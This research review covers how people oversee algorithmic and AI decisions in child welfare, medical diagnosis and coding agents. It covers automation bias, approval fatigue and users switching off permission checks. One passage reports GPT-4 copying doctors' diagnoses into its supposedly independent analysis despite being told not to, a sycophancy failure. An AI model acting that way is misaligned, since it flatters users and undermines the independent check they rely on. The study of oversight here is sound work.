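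Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those mislabelled that way. Screeners may consider missing a child in danger worse than troubling a family unnecessarily, though De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The screeners also took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

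The screeners knew what the caller had said, which was never part of the score's calculation, and they could open the original records, where the facts that the tool had turned into zeros were still correct. But they apparently did not detect the fault in the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have done so if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, although this might also have discouraged them from opening the records. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the screeners provided real-time oversight of single cases, but the county still needed systemic oversight to find out why the scores were wrong.

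The researchers recalculated the scores after some records had changed, which weakens the study. For example, an investigation might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If this raised the recalculated score, the screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the zeros did. The study also covers relatively few large errors, because most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

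### Whether overrides reduced racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. Just before the paper was presented, the county sent the researchers data with fewer errors in the identifiers for individual children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran the calculations with this data. The first three rows of the table come from the corrected analysis, and the last is calculated from its counts of children at each risk level.

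| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| Screeners with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, investigating every "high" score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points | 1.56 |

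Interviews with the workers suggest one reason their decisions differed less by race than the scores did. A blog post by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The score uses past contact with public institutions but not the caller's account. Workers who discount old records can therefore narrow a racial gap whether or not they intend to.

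County officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that workers can always override the tool, as Medical Xpress (2022) reported. They have a point, since the tool has never decided alone. The comparison also depends on which decision rule the researchers assume for the tool. Investigating every high score would cover 58% of all the children, a larger share than the screeners investigated in either racial group. The stricter rule in the last row gives a smaller difference but a larger ratio, so which rule looks fairer depends on which measure is used. By either measure, though, both rules produce a larger disparity than the screeners did.

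The evidence is mixed on whether the tool made the screeners' own decisions fairer. The first two rows of the table show almost no change. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied the second version and got opposite results from two methods. In the raw figures, the gap between Black and white children in the share investigated grew from 6.7 percentage points before the tool to 13.5 afterwards. When they adjusted for differences between the cases, including the children's risk scores, the adjusted gap shrank over the same period from 5.0 points to 3.4.

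The raw figures mix the tool's effect with changes in policy and in the families reported, so the adjustment is reasonable. But if the score overstates the risk to Black children, adjusting for it hides part of the disparity. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment in either group. A narrower gap could therefore mean that the county is bothering fewer families unnecessarily or that it is overlooking more children in danger.

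One way around this is to compare mistakes instead of investigations. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a study accepted for publication in 2026, found that the Allegheny tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and in removals from home. Their analysis of false positives and false negatives suggests that it also improved the welfare of both Black and white children. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because a tool can make workers' decisions more equal even if relying on the tool alone would produce less equal decisions than the workers make.

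Mistakes are also hard to measure. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been accurate for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. With the corrected data, the tool's figure fell to 48.4% and the workers' rose to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to using foster care as the standard, because the decision to investigate affects whether a child enters foster care, and workers are trying to do more than predict it.

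### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided part of this problem by using hospital records. *Better Together?* reports their randomised trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. They revised the results in February 2026.

Teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out the caller's allegation, looked up the family's history and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a risk of about 14%, and a score of 20 meant about 48%. The tool did not use the new allegation to calculate the score, and workers could already look up nearly all the information it did use.

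Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score by household, and children who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score without consequences, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components moved in the same direction. When the score was temporarily unavailable to a team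 that should have had it, children did about as well as those in the group without the tool. Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and hardly favoured children with high scores in either group, so the improvement did not come from following the score. But they chose better with the tool. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of the worrying kinds of hospital visit, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

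The score improved decisions even though they hardly followed it. Grimon and Mills' explanation is that it summarised the family's history, which left the team more time to ask what had changed. A child with a long history gets a high score, but the county may have investigated the family a few months ago and have little to gain from another visit, while a child with a low score may be newly in danger. Consistent with this explanation, teams with the tool wrote more often about custody and siblings, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The evidence from the notes is indirect, but the explanation fits the teams' choices better than the idea that they deferred to the score.

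Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams and the tool together did better than either alone. The trial directly supports only the claim that teams did better with the tool than without it. It had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law requires investigations in some cases whatever the score. They instead estimated, using assumptions that favoured the tool, what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The teams with the tool still did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

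The results on race are less certain. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. With it, this gap largely disappeared, but the trial included only 170 Black children. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a statistical software problem, and the reduction is no longer statistically significant.

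### Why discretion helped

The workers in both counties had information independent of the score, because they had the caller's account and the score left it out entirely. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study looked at the same X-ray as the AI. In Colorado, the omission was partly deliberate. The agency limited the information the tool used, which made it practical to build and reminded workers that their own expertise mattered. Adding the allegation might make the score more accurate but the workers less useful as a check on it.

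Allegheny's screeners were also already responsible for the decision, and practised at reading the records, before any score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Ten years after the tool's introduction, some of the county's screeners have probably never worked without it. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use suggests that they may need practice at assessing cases before they see a score.

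Finally, the workers were allowed to disagree with the score. Colorado's training gave examples of cases the score should not decide, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Allegheny made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, but a third of the "mandatory" cases in the wrong-score study still ended without an investigation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the workers in both counties had causal power as well as epistemic access.

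None of these studies varied the three conditions separately, so they can't show which mattered most. Other features may have helped too. Colorado's workers decided in groups, and staff in both counties had at least a few minutes for each case, unlike the operator of a missile-defence system.

### When discretion adds bias or inconsistency

Allegheny's records from before the tool show how uneven decisions can be when staff have no score to consult. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated scores for these older cases and found that the county had investigated only 51% of the highest-risk group, but 31% of the lowest. Some of this must reflect what callers said, but whether a case was investigated may also have depended on which staff member took the call. The default rules made decisions more consistent by limiting staff discretion.

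Overrides can also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges, like Allegheny's screeners, were formally free to override risk scores. The racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the gap.

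In 2019 the Harvard researchers Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which members of the public read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. The score made their estimates more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone. It also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. In further experiments, which included loan applications, participants were poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's.

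Grimon and Mills warn that the results of online experiments may not apply to complex social policy. Green and Chen's participants had no professional experience and little information beyond the profile, so they lacked most of what seems to have helped the child-protection workers. But an agency that takes away its workers' time or access to records could put them in much the same position.

Even experienced workers may disagree with a score for poor reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said the tool relied too much on history and lacked context. That criticism of such tools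 is fair, and the worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term made much the same argument. But the same criticism could justify almost any override, so an agency cannot tell from it alone whether the worker has noticed something important or is just defending a first impression. To find out, the agency would have to track what happens to the children, preferably through records that its own decisions do not affect, as the Colorado trial did with hospital visits.

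## Doctors whose AI assistant stops being reliable

Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with what callers had told them, but a doctor and a diagnostic AI often work from the same recording, image or case notes. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). This review protects patients only if doctors can tell when the AI is wrong, including when it has worked well until then.

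### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI is failing. The paper calls its 48 German-speaking participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each. The screen showed the patient's sex and age group, the position of the stethoscope and two graphs of the sound. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier tests as 96%.

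The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Sterz and colleagues discuss classifying first as a remedy for anchoring, and psychologists call it a form of cognitive forcing.

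| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than without it |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than without it |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58%, which is also lower than without it |

The figures for doctors without the AI come from the initial answers of the group that judged first. Those answers were about equally accurate from beginning to end, so the recordings had not become harder. The AI's recommendations were all wrong for the last ten recordings, so the doctors' 58% accuracy means they followed 42% of those recommendations.

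Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. On the last ten recordings, doctors who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, barely better than chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The doctors who judged first had done better before they saw the advice, so they must have abandoned some correct answers. With only 24 doctors in each group, this is stronger evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

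Afterwards, only six of the 48 doctors reported that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. Doctors' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers also fell, although these answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the doctors had the causal power to reject every recommendation but lacked epistemic access to the fault.

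### How a pair can beat the person and lose to the AI

The doctors also did worse than the AI while it was still working well, scoring 81% on the first ten recordings when the AI alone scored 90%. This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The review expresses the difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

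g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. On average, the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That would be about 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. But the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone.

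In one of the experiments, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The table shows one way this could happen with 100 reviews. The totals match the experiment, but the split between followed and overridden answers is invented.

| | AI right (73 reviews) | AI wrong (27 reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person follows the AI | 60 right | 18 wrong |
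| Person overrides the AI | 13 wrong | 9 right |

The pair gets 60 + 9 = 69 reviews right. The person gains 14 correct answers by using the AI, but the person's overrides correct nine of the AI's mistakes and spoil 13 of its correct answers. For any task with two possible answers,

pair's accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

where a is the AI's accuracy, w is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides, and c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects. The pair beats the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. If the AI is right 73% of the time, c has to be more than 2.7 times as large as w. If the AI is right 90% of the time, c has to be more than nine times as large, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times as large. As an AI improves, people have to be increasingly selective about when they override it, or they will lower its accuracy.

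While the AI was reliable, it was right 90% of the time, but the heart-sound doctors using it scored 81%. By the same formula, they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its mistakes they caught. They relied on it too little when it worked, as well as too much when it failed. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave an accurate AI too little weight.

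Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, for example, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, a doctor becomes less useful as a check on the AI's accuracy once the AI is clearly the better diagnostician, although the hospital may still need someone who can take over when the AI breaks down.

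Results also differed by type of task. The average g was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The creative figure is based on only 34 of the review's 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. One explanation is that a person who creates something can leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between them. Only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average g of +0.22 was also not statistically significant.

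The newest experiments in the review appeared seven months after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about doctors who use today's language models. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care. AI generally helped clinicians in these studies, but a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, which found possible but very uncertain benefits that depended on the task.

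### Language models that suggest diagnoses

A language model can read a whole case history and suggest diagnoses and further tests. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases in a 2024 trial, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases to test whether a better way of working with AI would help doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each suggested diagnosis. The 70 American doctors who took part scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they gave their own answers first, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors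 who used it.

The 75% score is for the initial answers of doctors who judged the case before consulting the AI, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from just looking at the case again. Still, the improvement is much larger than in the 2024 trial, and it came largely from fewer very low scores. When doctors revised their final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI, their score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

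*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

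The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and those who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since these averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones may have been about 28 points, assuming both groups did equally well on the other three. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

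*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI, and studied mistakes the AI made on its own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of them, an assistant followed the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, though doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

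When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see the suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so a misleading case can evidently lead both the doctor and the AI to the same error. Only the 17-point difference could reflect automation bias, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In practice, doctors may be least likely to catch the errors they would have made anyway. Trials with planted errors may miss this problem if the researchers choose errors that doctors would be unlikely to make alone.

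### Four remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to help people recognise bad advice, the most popular being to have the AI explain itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In a study of 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points to 61.7%. Adding image-based explanations raised it to 63.9%, an improvement that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports was not statistically significant.

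Written explanations may work better because a doctor can check the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or with no advice. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons made a significant difference. The list also seemed to make mistakes more persuasive. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% for the bare diagnosis.

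However, GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or a list (65%, counting only the top item). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured it. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from better advice, and it is unclear how much came from the explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers.

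Another remedy is to display the AI's confidence. This also made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, but a more elaborate version has had some success. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

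The score for each recommendation was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so in effect the doctors had a second opinion from other models. This is a promising way to catch an error in one model, but it may work less well for mistakes that language models share, because all three could rate the same wrong diagnosis highly. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

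Neither trial that compared the two orders found that doctors were more accurate overall when they judged the case before seeing the AI's analysis, though that order has the most intuitive appeal. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. One possible reason is that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when it had received them first, compared with 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, and they connect its failure to do so with sycophancy. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the analysis until the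 doctor has committed to an answer.

The evidence on training is more limited. The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course did not stop planted errors from misleading them, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the damage. People may need practice with feedback more than instruction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, pairs tended to do better (g = +0.30), though this estimate is uncertain.

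This would make sense if people need to see the correct answers before they can learn which explanations to believe. But no experiment in the review varied only the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to get in medicine, because doctors may not discover a missed diagnosis until much later, if at all.

### Outside the laboratory

The doctors in these trials mostly worked with unfamiliar tools for about an hour. A doctor who has used a tool for a year may know which patients it does badly on, or may have stopped checking it. Schlicker and colleagues expect that long experience with an accurate AI could increase trust in it, which would make a later fault harder to notice. Fatigue and time pressure, which their experiment left out, could also make faults harder to notice.

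The failures were also artificial, since a real AI is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 patients. It is more likely to fail on one group of patients or to deteriorate slowly, and both should be harder to detect than a complete breakdown. On the other hand, the doctors judging heart sounds had only a recording and a few facts about the patient. In a clinic, they could talk to the patient, take their blood pressure and order more tests, so they may have more reason to trust their own judgment there.

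The doctors in these experiments also had no colleagues to ask. A doctor who disagrees with the AI three times in a morning may blame a run of difficult cases, but would be more suspicious if two colleagues had the same experience. MASAI's radiologists could take a doubtful mammogram to a consensus meeting, and Colorado's child-protection workers decided in teams. Experiments on isolated doctors may therefore underestimate what hospital staff can notice together. These experiments also can't show whether patients are harmed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task instead of outcomes for patients.

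At least one AI tool has performed poorly in hospitals without routine use revealing the problem. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that researchers tested independently after hospitals had adopted it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would rate the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

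Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems across many patients instead of leaving this to individual doctors. Their results suggest this could work. The doctors' accuracy implies that they rejected 58% of the AI's recommendations on the last ten recordings, compared with at most 29% on the first ten. Anyone counting these disagreements would have seen them at least double, even though most of the doctors had noticed nothing. Gaube and colleagues would call such monitoring systemic oversight. It still depends on doctors disagreeing with the AI often enough for a pattern to emerge, which may become less likely if they lose the skill to diagnose without it.

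### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to Sánchez, after the doctors had begun to use AI routinely, this share fell by about a fifth in examinations without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

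The AI helps while it is switched on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez also describes, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall while its doctors become worse at finding them without the AI. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants.

The Polish study was observational, however. It compared examinations before and after the introduction of AI and did not randomly assign doctors to use it, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when they knew the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez sees the result as a signal that needs further research and considers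 the size and duration of any effect unknown.

If the loss of skill is real, judging first may be worthwhile even though it did not make doctors more accurate in the trials. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on AI-assisted stethoscopes, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) recommend that doctors keep practising by comparing the AI's interpretation with what they heard themselves. Schlicker and colleagues also think independent assessments may preserve skills, but neither group has tested this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they judged first.

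## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. While doctors in the diagnostic trials usually had several minutes for each patient, a programmer who works with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day. Each comes as a permission prompt, a message that halts the agent until the user answers. These prompts are approval gates, and the companies that make coding agents can record how people respond.

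### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix an online shop that charges tax twice. With manual approval, the session might go as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What the user can do | The user's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Reads the code and proposes a fix | Approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes | Gate |
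| Edit | Asks to change the file that calculates tax | Approve or refuse the change | Gate |
| First test | Asks to run the shop's tests | Approve once, refuse, or grant standing permission for such commands | Gate |
| Later tests | Runs the tests again under the standing permission | Watch and interrupt | Supervisor |
| Database | Asks to run a script that corrects past orders | Approve or refuse | Gate |
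| Review | Reports that it has finished | Read the changed code, then accept it or send it back | Gate for the code, too late for the database |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is in the loop when the agent needs an answer to continue, and on the loop once a standing permission covers the action. No change enters the shop's shared code without the final review, but if the script has already overwritten a thousand orders, the review cannot restore them, even if the new code is perfect.

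Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction from the user led to about ten actions by the agent. Based on a language model's classification of the sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts therefore mostly concern how the work is done, which people have largely left to the agent.

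Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. Anthropic then began changing the default to "auto mode", in which another model reviews the agent's actions. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though a few configurations still start with manual approval. Most of the usage data predates the change.

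### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one permission prompt in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more closely than permission prompts. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, since it can be safe and still be a bad way to do the job.

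Many programmers take steps to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands, and many of these rules covered practically any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 agent users. Thirteen chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

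Weak user review is partly due to the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a user who read it carefully might not have known what they were approving.

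### Whether experienced users still check

Programmers let coding agents run without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

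The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers such stops a useful form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

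Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve every step, but watch the agent and step in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt. However, users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop an action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

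The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

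Wu and colleagues also asked the same developers how they reviewed code and how they approved actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

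Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. These are developers' own accounts of their habits, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without close review.

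Experienced users therefore seem to have found a better way to keep the agent's work on course, but there is little evidence that it is also better at stopping harmful actions. Interrupting works well when a bad approach takes ten minutes to unfold, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone has read it.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of code changes, were less likely to give approval without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. These developers may just be more careful, but the explanation fits the complaint that many prompts hide an action's effects.

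### Four shortcuts

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, for example by listing files it must never delete. They also planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it while it worked. Most gave agents small tasks, so a quick look at the end seemed enough.

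Reviewing the result was harder than it sounds. The developers had not written the code and found it slow to understand, and each time the agent fixed one problem they felt they had to check everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but the agent may not have followed it.
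- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. This depends on the tests covering everything that matters.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd. This can reveal a missing file, but a subtle mistake may look perfectly normal.
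- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the lines "looked legit".

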